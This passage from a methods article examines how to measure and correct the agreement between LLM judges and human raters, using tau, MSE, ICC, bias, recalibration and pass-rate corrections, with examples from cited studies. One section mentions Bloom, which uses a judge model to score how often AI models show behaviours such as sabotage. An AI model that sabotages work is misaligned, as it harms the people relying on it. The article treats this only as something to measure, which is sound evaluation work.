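Zhang and colleagues don't publish the judge's mean rating or its spread, but they do report ICC3, a form of intraclass correlation that ignores a constant offset. With two sets of ratings, ICC3 is twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances. Putting this into the formula for MSE gives

MSE = bias² + (1 − ICC3) × (judge variance + human variance)

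For consistency, ICC3 rose from 0.186 to 0.319, which on its own would have lowered the MSE. The human variance was the same before and after training. The MSE could therefore only have risen because the judge's bias grew or its ratings became more spread out.

The figures don't show which of these happened, but the human ratings suggest a possible explanation. According to *ReFeR* (2024), about 1,300 of the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, the dataset behind this task, have a consistency score of 5. A stricter judge could raise tau by finding more of the few faulty summaries, but also raise MSE by giving too many good summaries a low rating. This explanation fits the results, but confirming it would require the judge's ratings.

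Because the human ratings are so skewed toward 5, a judge that always answered 5 would have an MSE of only 16 × 300 / 1,600 = 3.0, even if people had given a 1 to all 300 summaries they didn't rate 5. The trained model's MSE was 3.476, so it almost certainly did worse than that judge, even though its tau had nearly doubled.

For engagement, ICC3 rose from 0.289 to 0.364. That rise can account for at most 0.2 of the 0.575 drop in MSE, so most of the drop must have come from a smaller bias or a narrower spread. Tau's fall to 0.048 is harder to explain. ICC3 can't exceed Pearson's correlation when both are positive, so Pearson's correlation was at least 0.364.

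A few extreme items could cause such a gap. Suppose people and a judge each give 30 items a 2, 30 items a 3 and three items a 5. They agree on all three 5s but on only 12 of the 2s and 12 of the 3s. Pearson's correlation is 0.45 and tau-b is exactly 0, because the judge matches the human ratings on the three top items but does worse than chance on the rest. A misprint could also explain the gap.

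Zhang and colleagues suggest that the engagement data may have contained too few good examples. On consistency, the two measures may have disagreed partly because the researchers chose the version with the highest tau, regardless of its MSE. Selecting for high tau can't explain the engagement result, because tau itself fell on the test items.

### Finding the cause in four steps

Anyone with the individual ratings can do better than this kind of inference. It helps to check for simple faults before calculating more coefficients.

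**1. Print the table of human ratings against judge ratings.** With human ratings as rows and judge ratings as columns, some problems are visible at once:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Most counts lie beside the diagonal, all on the same side | The judge is too harsh or too lenient |
| Nearly all counts are in one or two columns | The judge hardly distinguishes between items |
| Low human ratings get higher ones from the judge, and high ones get lower | The judge avoids the ends of the scale |
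| Counts run along the opposite diagonal | The judge treats 1 as the best rating |
| A few counts sit in far corners | Software misread the answer, or the judge misunderstood the item |

Misread answers are common enough to check for. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had trouble processing up to 20% of one small model's outputs, compared with under 3% for the other judges.

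**2. Comparing the means.** A good correlation can hide a difference in means, as *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) shows. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate another model's business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To validate the judge, 16 practising managers rated ten of the decisions. The last column gives the square of the bias, which is the difference between Claude's mean rating and the managers'. The MSE cannot be lower than this square.

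| Criterion | Rank correlation | Judge mean | Human mean | Bias² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 | 1.32 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 | 2.13 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 | 1.19 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 | 0.26 |

For agreement with the decision, the judge ordered the decisions fairly well but rated them more than a point lower than the managers did. Actionability had the weakest correlation and by far the smallest offset. The two measures disagree most clearly on constraint adherence, where the judge had a correlation of 0.90 but an MSE of at least 2.13. Ratings from 1 to 5 with a mean of 4.66 can't have a variance above (5 − 4.66) × (4.66 − 1) = 1.24, so a constant baseline that always predicts the mean would have an MSE of at most 1.24.

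Ozturk Birim and colleagues mainly used the judge to compare decisions made from vague and clear instructions, and a constant offset doesn't affect such comparisons. But they also report that the judge's mean rating for constraint adherence rose from 3.15 to 4.53 when the instructions became clearer. Managers might have seen a much smaller improvement, since their ratings were already close to 5. The correlation of 0.70 is also uncertain because it is based on only ten decisions, with a rough 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.93.

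*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, reports absolute error alongside correlations for this reason. It also checks agreement on pass or fail.

If the model's ratings have a much smaller standard deviation than the human ratings, the model may be avoiding the ends of the scale or may be unable to tell the items apart. A high correlation between the two sets of ratings suggests the first explanation, and widening the spread of the model's ratings is worthwhile only in that case.

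**4. Remaining scatter.** The error left after accounting for the means and spreads comes from disagreement about which items deserve higher ratings. Some of this is noise in the human reference, which can be estimated from the within-item variance. Reading the items with the largest errors may show whether the rest is related to a shared feature, such as length or topic.

In Tiwari's comparison of two models, both clearly overrated answers, with 95% intervals for the bias of 20 to 26 points for LLaMA-3-8B and 7 to 12 for Qwen2.5-7B. But most of the problem is scatter. Their Pearson correlations with human ratings were only 0.275 and 0.340, so even the best straight-line correction would leave their MSE only 8% and 12% below the constant baseline.

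### Recalibrating with a line or a step function

Recalibration maps a judge's ratings onto the human scale without changing the judge. The simplest useful rule is a straight line:

corrected rating = intercept + slope × judge's rating

The line with the lowest MSE has a slope equal to Pearson's correlation times the standard deviation of the human ratings, divided by that of the judge's ratings. Its intercept makes the mean of the adjusted ratings equal the human mean. For Judge A, the line adds one point to every rating. For Judge C, the slope and intercept are both about 0.78, so a 3 becomes 3.10, a 4 becomes 3.88 and a 5 becomes 4.65. Judge B always gives the same rating, so the best line can only replace it with the human mean, 3.8.

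After this correction, the remaining MSE is the constant baseline's MSE times (1 − r²), where r is Pearson's correlation. Ranking judges on the same items by their corrected MSE therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of r.

The alternative is an order-preserving step function, which statisticians call isotonic regression. It allows the correction to differ from level to level:

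1. For each rating the judge gives, calculate the mean human rating of those items.
2. If a higher judge rating has a lower human mean than the one below it, merge the two groups and use their joint mean.
3. Repeat until the means no longer fall as the judge's rating rises.

The items that Judge C rated 3, 4 and 5 received average human ratings of 3, 4 and 4.5, respectively. No merging is necessary, so these averages are the corrected ratings. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes, this method exactly preserves the mean human rating of the items used to fit it.

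| | Original MSE | Line, same ten items | Step function, same ten items | Line, fitted without the item it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Judge C | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The original MSE ranks Judge C first and Judge A last. After the correction, MSE ranks Judge A first, Judge C second and Judge B third, the same order as tau.

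The last column shows why the rule needs separate data. Here, each item's correction comes from a line fitted to the other nine items. Judge A still has no error, because any nine items have the same offset. But Judge C's MSE is 0.76, worse than with no correction. Nine items are too few to estimate its slope, and the apparent improvement to 0.47 came from fitting and testing the line on the same ratings.

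Neither rule can reverse the order of two items unless the line has a negative slope. Both can still change tau-b, because merging levels or rounding creates ties. Rounding can also undo the correction. For example, Judge C's corrected ratings of 3.10, 3.88 and 4.65 round back to 3, 4 and 5.

Both rules also depend on the numbers given to the human levels. The step function uses only the order of the judge's levels, but it averages human ratings, so unequal spacing between the human levels would change the result.

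### Matching the distribution instead

Some researchers want the judge's ratings to have the same distribution as human ratings, which is a different goal from minimizing MSE. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the judge's mean and standard deviation to those of human scores on a small set of conversations. It fitted such corrections on sets of 8, 32 and 128 conversations and tested them on conversations outside each set. Matching the mean and standard deviation makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it can increase the error on individual items, as it would for Judge C.

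Quantile matching adjusts the whole distribution. If 30% of a judge's ratings are 3 or lower, each 3 becomes the rating that 30% of human ratings fall at or below. This would correct Judge A perfectly and leave Judge C's ratings unchanged. It would turn Judge B's 4s into 5s, because 4 is Judge B's highest rating and 5 is the highest human rating. Judge B's MSE would rise from 0.8 to 2.2.

Quantile matching did much better when Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods using four main judges and five datasets with five-level ratings. It lowered the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53, and gave the best overall results. Although the corrections improved agreement in value, they did not change agreement in order as measured by the median tau-b, which was 0.450 both before and after correction across all methods and datasets.

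Correction also brought the errors of cheaper judges closer to those of expensive ones. On average, it reduced the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84%, to 0.023, although this doesn't mean the two order items equally well. For Qwen3.5-2b, the gap to GPT-5 widened from 0.082 to 0.197, but the trouble processing this model's outputs may have contributed.

### How much data, and when a correction fails

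A simple correction needs fewer human ratings than a flexible one. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that could reshape the whole distribution. With 100 human-rated items, the straight-line correction matched the human distribution better and had about the same error on individual items. With 1,500, the neural network was better on every measure. Subasic and colleagues found that methods learning from one item or a small batch at a time were usually within about 10% of their best result after 100 items and about 6% after 200.

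A correction fitted to one kind of content may also not work on another. For example, a judge may be too harsh on legal answers and too lenient on stories, so a single line fitted to both would correct neither well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) therefore fits a separate step function for each judge and dataset. On BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with a different rubric for each item, none of the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested reduced the error to the level typical of the other datasets.

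Even on the same kind of content, new items can fall outside the range of the old ones. Judge C's line would turn a 1 into 1.55, but Judge C gave no 1s or 2s among the ten items, so the 1.55 is a guess. Collecting a few new human ratings from time to time would show whether the bias is still close to zero.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations and step functions to correct three judges that scored medical diagnoses too strictly. The correction removed the average difference between the judges' scores and the panel's. But it raised low scores while the maximum stayed at 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range and differences between diagnoses looked smaller.

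A rule that uses only the judge's rating must give items with the same rating the same corrected value. Judge C gives a 3 to three items that people rated 2, 3 and 4. The best corrected value for these items is 3, which is still off by one level for two of them. Judge C's MSE of 0.45 under the step function is therefore the lowest that any such rule could reach on these ten items.

### Modelling why people and judges differ

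A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information beyond the rating. For example, *Causal Judge Evaluation* also includes the length of each response in its correction, which improved the ranking in its experiments.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a more general model called Bridge. It assumes that each response has an underlying quality on a continuous scale, as people see it, and that cutoffs divide this scale into rating levels. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own version of the quality:

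judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the response

Here β stretches or shrinks the scale, and each γ measures how much a feature such as length shifts the judge's ratings away from human ratings. Bridge estimates the cutoffs between rating levels from the data, so the levels don't need to be equally spaced.

The human score isn't observable, so Maia Polo and colleagues start from the probabilities the judge gives each rating. They find the underlying scores and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. They then fit an ordinal logistic regression, a standard model for ordered categories, to predict the human ratings from these scores and the chosen features.

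They tested Bridge with six judges on BiGGen Bench and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. Using only 20 to 320 human labels and no extra features, it predicted human judgments better than the judges' own probabilities did. Its predictions were more accurate, had lower cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and gave probabilities closer to the actual frequencies. On BiGGen Bench, it also clearly beat an ordinary logistic regression. This is compatible with the poor results of Subasic and colleagues on that benchmark, because a correction can improve predictions substantially and still leave a large error.

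Without extra features, Bridge keeps the order of the judge's underlying scores as long as β is positive. The features let it change that order. Adding them improved cross-entropy on both datasets, but accuracy rose noticeably only on Chatbot Arena, and most of the improvement came from the version without features.

By these estimates, all six judges rated longer responses lower than people did on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit for creative and engaging responses and more for bold text. The length result seems to contradict the common finding that judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict with one earlier study to the fact that it used averages for whole systems, while they compared individual responses. Both findings could also be true if judges favour long answers less strongly than people do.

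These estimates are associations and can't show that length itself causes the difference, since longer responses may differ in other ways. They also depend on the model's form and on which features the researchers included. When Maia Polo and colleagues added a moderate curve to the judge's scores in a simulation, the estimated effects of the features stayed accurate, but the estimate of β became much less accurate. The human-like scores that Bridge produces are therefore less certain than its findings about which features people and judges value differently.

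## Choosing the measure that fits the use

Which of the three judges in the ten-item example is best depends on what someone does with the ratings:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean human rating of the judge's top-rated items | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Items people rated 4 or 5 that the judge rates below 4 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Items people rated below 4 that the judge rates 4 or 5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
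| Judge's mean rating (human mean: 3.8) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Judge A is the best at finding the top items and the worst at estimating the average. With a cut-off of 4, it never accepts a poor item but rejects most of the good ones.

### Picking the best response

Someone who keeps only the best of several drafts needs a judge that ranks the top drafts correctly. Judge A gives its highest rating to items 9 and 10, the two that people rated 5. Judge C gives its highest rating to item 9 and to item 7, which people did not rate 5. MSE is a poor guide for this use because a constant offset in a judge's ratings can raise MSE without changing which draft is kept.

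Tau is better than mean squared error (MSE) when the ratings are used to pick the best item, but it gives mistakes at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as mistakes at the top. Suppose people rate five drafts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One model swaps the ratings of the two worst drafts, and another swaps those of the two best. Both models have a tau of 0.8 and an MSE of 0.4, but only the second rates the wrong draft highest.

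A more direct measure is the highest human rating among the drafts minus the human rating of the draft the judge rates highest, averaged over prompts. If several drafts tie for the judge's top rating, their mean human rating is subtracted instead. If the ten items are treated as drafts for one prompt, this loss is 0 for Judge A, 1.2 for Judge B and 0.5 for Judge C. The measure penalises ties at the top, which tau-b can miss, as it did when Gondara and colleagues compared rating formats.

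### Ranking systems

To rank AI systems, the judge has to put their average ratings in the right order. An offset doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every system, but it can if the judge overrates some systems more than others.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) ranks language models by how well they translate English sentences into another language and back. Three small models rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived, and the score was the mean of their ratings. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the results to validate this score. The models' mean ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the linguists' and were 0.21 points lower on average.

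Burkert and colleagues argue that this offset doesn't affect the ranking, because the same three judges score every system. That only follows if each judge is equally strict with every system. A judge may well favour models from its own company, so the researchers also measured this bias. It added about 0.03 points to a judge's rating and about 0.01 to the mean of the three, far too little to matter for most comparisons.

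The offset did vary with the language. The judges' ratings were 0.29 points lower than the linguists' for languages with plenty of training data, 0.35 lower for a middle group, and no lower for languages with little data. If these figures are taken at face value, the judges' ratings understate the gap between the first and last groups by 0.29 points, or 0.07 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. That wouldn't change the benchmark's main finding, since German scores 0.88 and Fijian 0.29.

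Burkert and colleagues chose the 300 items by taking equal numbers from four bands of the judges' own scores, which may have caused some of this pattern. Good translations are common in German, so a low score there is more likely than one in Fijian to be a judge's mistake, in which case the linguists would rate the translation higher. Sampling equally from the bands also tends to raise the correlation, as other ways of deliberately varying a sample do.

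Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared model judges with human raters on system averages. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, covers ten responses to each of 1,000 mental health conversations. Three people with psychiatric training and four model judges rated the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The researchers averaged each system's ratings over all the conversations, then calculated one ICC for consistency, which ignores a constant offset, and one for absolute agreement, which penalises it.

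| Judge and attribute | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Bias | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | 0.85 | 0.48 | +0.77 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, empathy | 0.84 | 0.29 | +0.82 | 1.39 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.26 | 0.12 | +0.25 | 0.53 |

The judges gave higher ratings than people in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute. GPT-4o could still rank the systems by empathy fairly well, but its average ratings would make every system seem much more empathetic than people think it is. These estimates are also uncertain because each ICC is based on only nine systems. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

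MSE would lead to the opposite conclusion about which attributes the judges handle well. It is lowest for safety, where consistency is poor, and high for empathy and guidance, where consistency is good. Nearly all the responses were safe, and the average human safety rating was about 4.7, so even an uninformative judge could get a low MSE by giving ratings near that average.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack the expertise to rate safety. Another possible reason is that the systems hardly differed in safety. Their average human ratings ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, and an ICC falls when the things being rated vary less. We therefore can't tell from these results how well the judges would recognise a dangerous response. Testing that would take a sample with many more dangerous responses.

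### Applying a cut-off

If someone publishes every answer rated 4 or higher, only errors that cross the cut-off matter. Judge A passes only two of the seven items that people passed, even though its tau-b is 1. MSE doesn't isolate these errors either. If one judge gives 3s to five answers that people rated 2, and another gives 3s to five answers that people rated 4, the two have the same MSE as long as all their other ratings match people's. But only the second judge makes errors at the cut-off, because it rejects five answers that people passed.

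Two error rates are therefore worth reporting, the share of good items that the judge rejects and the share of poor items that it accepts. They are 71% and 0% for Judge A, 0% and 100% for Judge B, and 14% and 33% for Judge C. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two rates, which can be important. For example, a safety filter usually does more harm by letting through a dangerous answer than by blocking a harmless one.

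Youden's J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It is 0.29 for Judge A, 0 for Judge B and 0.52 for Judge C. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it equals Somers' D with the human verdicts as the reference.

Researchers need enough items on both sides of the cut-off to estimate the error rates. If a random sample of 100 answers contains five poor ones and the judge rejects all five, its true rate of accepting poor answers could still be as high as 45%. Researchers can add poor answers to estimate that rate more precisely, but they should keep the random sample to estimate how common such answers are.

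Bloom tests how often AI models show a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and the main result is the share of conversations that reach a cut-off of 7. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared 11 judge models with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86. Anthropic, which released Bloom and makes the Claude models, reports 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

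The correlation supports using Claude Opus 4.1 to order conversations, although with only 40 conversations a rough 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.93. It can't validate the cut-off of 7, because a judge that scored every conversation two points lower would have the same correlation but report the behaviour less often. Gupta and colleagues recognised this and also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Claude and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups, and the few conversations that one rated low and the other high showed no systematic error. This is a much better check for their purpose, but swaps between medium and high matter just as much as swaps between low and high, because they also change the share of conversations scoring 7 or more.

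The Claude judges also had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how well the other models could do with prompts refined for them.

### Estimating an average

Someone who only wants the average rating of a large set of answers needs a judge with low bias. Errors on single items matter less, because those in opposite directions cancel out. A small sample of human ratings can correct a judge's bias. The full procedure, called prediction-powered inference, is:

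1. Have the judge rate all the answers, and take the mean.
2. Have people rate a random sample of similar answers, and have the judge rate these too.
3. On that sample, subtract the human rating from the judge's rating for each answer, and average the differences.
4. Subtract this average difference from the mean in step 1.

If Judge C's mean over 1,000 answers is 3.6 and it rates the sample 0.1 higher than people do, the corrected mean is 3.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this estimator for right-or-wrong labels and shows that it is unbiased for samples of any size. It is unbiased because the judge's expected mean equals the human mean plus the bias, which step 3 estimates.

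The corrected mean is still uncertain. If the two sets of answers don't overlap, its squared standard error is the variance of the judge's ratings divided by the size of the first set, plus the variance of the errors divided by the size of the second. With the variances from the ten items, 1,000 answers rated only by the judge and 50 rated by both, this gives:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | 50 human ratings alone |
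|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin of error | ±0.05 | ±0.24 | ±0.20 | ±0.24 |

After correction, Judge A gives by far the most precise estimate, although its uncorrected mean was the furthest from the human mean. Its errors are all the same, so the sample measures them exactly. Judge B adds nothing to the human ratings. A researcher should look at the bias if the mean will not be corrected, and at the variance of the errors (MSE minus squared bias) if it will be.

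If the errors vary more than the human ratings do, the correction makes the estimate less precise than one from the human sample alone. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's ratings a weight that can shrink to nearly zero if they are uninformative.

Finding a bias can take very few human ratings. Kucia and colleagues counted how many essays they needed for a 95% bootstrap interval for the bias to exclude zero. Llama 3.1 70B's grammar grades were about a point too low, and five essays were enough to detect this. Its grades for overall quality were only 0.05 too low with the longer prompt, and detecting that took 515 essays in one portion of the data and 1,460 in the other.

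These counts are probably too low, because the researchers checked the interval after every five essays and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. Correcting a bias also requires estimating its size. For grammar, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so five essays would leave a margin of error of at least half a point, and 50 would reduce it to about 0.17.

In the same study, Llama's grades for essay content with the longer prompt had a kappa of only 0.41 but a bias of 0.02. They would give a good estimate of the average grade for a large group of students, but an unreliable grade for any one student. The grammar grades would be misleading for both purposes until someone corrected the offset.

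### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, there is an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good items that it passes, and its specificity, the share of poor items that it fails:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judge A passes 20% of the ten items. Its sensitivity is 2/7 and its specificity is 1, so the corrected rate is 0.2 / (2/7) = 70%, the same as the human rate. The correction is exact here because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same ten items, but in practice they are estimated from a sample.

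Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the denominator is Youden's J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. For Judge A, an error of 2 percentage points in the pass rate becomes an error of 7 points. For Judge B, J is 0, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Sensitivity and specificity estimated on one system may not hold for another, and correcting with the wrong figures can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose people would pass 60% of system X's answers and 65% of system Y's. The judge has a specificity of 0.8 for both, but a sensitivity of 0.9 for X and only 0.7 for Y, perhaps because Y writes in an unfamiliar style. It passes 62% of X's answers and 52.5% of Y's. Correcting both with the figures for X gives 60% and 46%. Y is 5 points better than X, but the correction changes its apparent deficit from 9.5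 points to almost 14.

Fiedler found a similar reversal with real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong estimate of which was more accurate. On mathematics questions, the differences in J were much smaller and the estimates were more reliable. A researcher should therefore estimate J separately for each system before sharing a correction, although this uses up some of the human labels that sharing was meant to save.

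### Standing in for a human rater

A model that replaces one of several human raters needs to match human ratings in both order and value. It should agree with them about as closely as another person would, so the comparison also needs a human baseline.

The three linguists who validated M-GATE had an average correlation of 0.71 with each other, and the three-model panel had a correlation of 0.78 with the mean of their ratings. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for single ratings and the second is for a mean of three. A fourth linguist who had a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others would have a correlation of about 0.79 with their mean, so the panel is about as good as one linguist. Burkert and colleagues instead take the panel's higher figure as a sign that it agrees with the linguists at least as well as they agree among themselves. A single model from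 the panel is somewhat worse than a linguist, with an average correlation of 0.65 with a single linguist.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. The judge model's ratings correlated at 0.49 with a single clinician's, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other, so the judge model predicted a clinician's rating slightly better than another clinician did.

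That result doesn't rule out a constant offset, which would matter if someone used the ratings to flag dangerous chatbots. The same study reports an ICC of 0.73 between the judge and a psychiatrist as evidence of absolute agreement, but it labels this ICC(3,1), which usually refers to the form that ignores a constant offset. The mean difference between the two sets of ratings would show whether there is one.

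Sometimes people agree too little to provide a useful baseline. In a test of an assistant for astronomers, Riggi and colleagues found that the model judge was within one point of an astronomer's rating 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the criterion. Two astronomers were within one point of each other 65% to 76% of the time. Yet quadratic weighted kappa between the judge and the astronomers was between −0.04 and 0.14, and the rank correlations were between −0.14 and 0.20. Being within one point was easy because most ratings were close together.

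The judge's mean rating was within 0.3 points of the astronomers' on every criterion, so its ratings might be good enough to estimate a rough average. They don't support using the judge to pick the best answers. But they also don't show that the judge is worse than an astronomer, because the astronomers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.03 and 0.31).

Tiwari found low correlations with human ratings for two small models. Human disagreement can't explain them, because the nine people in that study had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97% of the answers. Repeating a judge's ratings tests its consistency but not its agreement with people.

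### Choosing a version of a judge during training

Researchers who train a judge save several versions during training and have to choose one. The measure they use to choose should depend on what the judge will do. If it will rank items, it makes sense to choose the version with the highest tau, as Zhang and colleagues did. If it will apply a cut-off, the two error rates at that cut-off are a better criterion.

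If researchers will recalibrate the judge's ratings with a straight line, the version with the highest Pearson correlation will have the lowest MSE afterward. If both the order and the values of the ratings matter, researchers can set a maximum acceptable MSE and choose the version with the highest tau among those that meet it.

### One coefficient or several

A single coefficient that reflects both order and value has clear attractions. It makes it easy to compare many judges, and researchers who commit to it in advance can't pick whichever measure flatters their judge. Quadratic weighted kappa, the absolute-agreement ICC and Krippendorff's alpha all penalise an offset as well as a poor ordering, and they give a judge like Judge B a score of about zero. Alpha can also handle more than two raters and missing ratings. These are the results for the ten items, with squared differences between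 levels for alpha:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 |

Like kappa, the absolute-agreement ICC doesn't distinguish Judge A from Judge C. Alpha is higher for Judge C because it penalises the offset more heavily. None of these three coefficients shows what is wrong with either judge, but comparing the absolute-agreement ICC with the consistency ICC does. Judge A's ICC rises to 1 in the consistency form, which ignores the offset.

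Badawi and colleagues argue for using intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) rather than MSE. In one of their illustrations, a judge rates the empathy of five systems exactly 0.8 points too high, so its MSE is 0.64 even though it ranks them perfectly. In another, a judge's average relevance scores are close to people's but in an unrelated order. The printed scores for this second judge have an MSE of only 0.17 and a correlation of exactly 0 with the human scores. Choosing by MSE alone would mean picking the second judge, even though its scores are useless for ranking.

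The objection is sound, but reporting a constant baseline and the bias alongside MSE also answers it. The constant baseline's MSE is 0.49 in the first illustration and 0.05 in the second, so the second judge's MSE is more than three times its baseline. The first judge's bias of +0.8 accounts for all of its MSE, since 0.8² = 0.64.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also argue that an agreement coefficient can't show how the judge and people disagree. They fit a model that estimates each item's underlying quality from the ratings. One of their statistics compares the range of quality that the judge distinguishes with the range that people distinguish, and another measures the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. They interpret similar ranges with distant distributions as a sign that the judge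 is too strict or too lenient. Both statistics are calculated without matching the estimates by item, so they can't show whether the judge and people rate the same items highest. They can therefore supplement tau but not replace it.

A high coefficient can also give people too much confidence in later results. Arawjo describes a simulated study that combined several judges, had two people rate a random sample, and found "substantial agreement" between the judges and people. A significance test on the judges' uncorrected scores still showed a convincing difference where none existed.

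A combined coefficient is a useful summary, especially for comparing judges on the same items, but it should appear alongside the bias and a measure of order.

### A decision table and a reporting list

| Use of the ratings | Most harmful error | Main measure | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response | Wrong order at the top | Human rating lost by taking the judge's choice | Somers' D or tau-a within prompts |
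| Ranking systems | Offsets that differ between systems | Tau on system averages | Bias for each system |
| Applying a cut-off | Ratings on the wrong side of it | Share of good items rejected and of poor items accepted | Bias |
| Estimating an average | Bias | Bias, with an interval | Variance of the errors, if correcting the average |
| Replacing a human rater | Wrong order or wrong values | Tau-b and MSE, beside those of a held-out person | Spread of the ratings |
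| Choosing a version during training | Depends on the judge's later use | The measure for that use | The other measures, in case they got worse |

A report should also describe the grading model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the grading model's name, any changes to it, an example prompt, and how the researchers combined repeated scores. If they compared the model with people, it also calls for the number of human graders, their qualifications, and whether they graded all the items or only some. It does not specify which agreement statistic to use.

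The following list covers most uses of ratings on an ordinal scale. The figures are for Judge C, and the human baseline comes from the three-rater version of the example.

- The version of tau, with the tied pairs: tau-b is 0.56, and of 45 pairs, people alone tied 9, the judge alone tied 11, and both tied 3.
- The number of groups in which tau was undefined, and what happened to them: none, because the items weren't grouped.
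- MSE beside the constant baseline: 0.50 against 0.76.
- The bias with its sign, and the spread of both sets of ratings: +0.1, with a spread of 0.70 for the judge and 0.87 for people.
- Error rates at any cut-off in use: at 4, the judge rejects 1 of 7 good items and accepts 1 of 3 poor ones.
- Intervals, and whether they come from resampling items, prompts or systems: resampling isn't needed for the MSE, whose rough 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.83.
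- A human baseline with the same target: against the mean of two raters, the judge has an MSE of 0.6 and a tau-b of 0.52, and a held-out person has 0.9 and 0.43.
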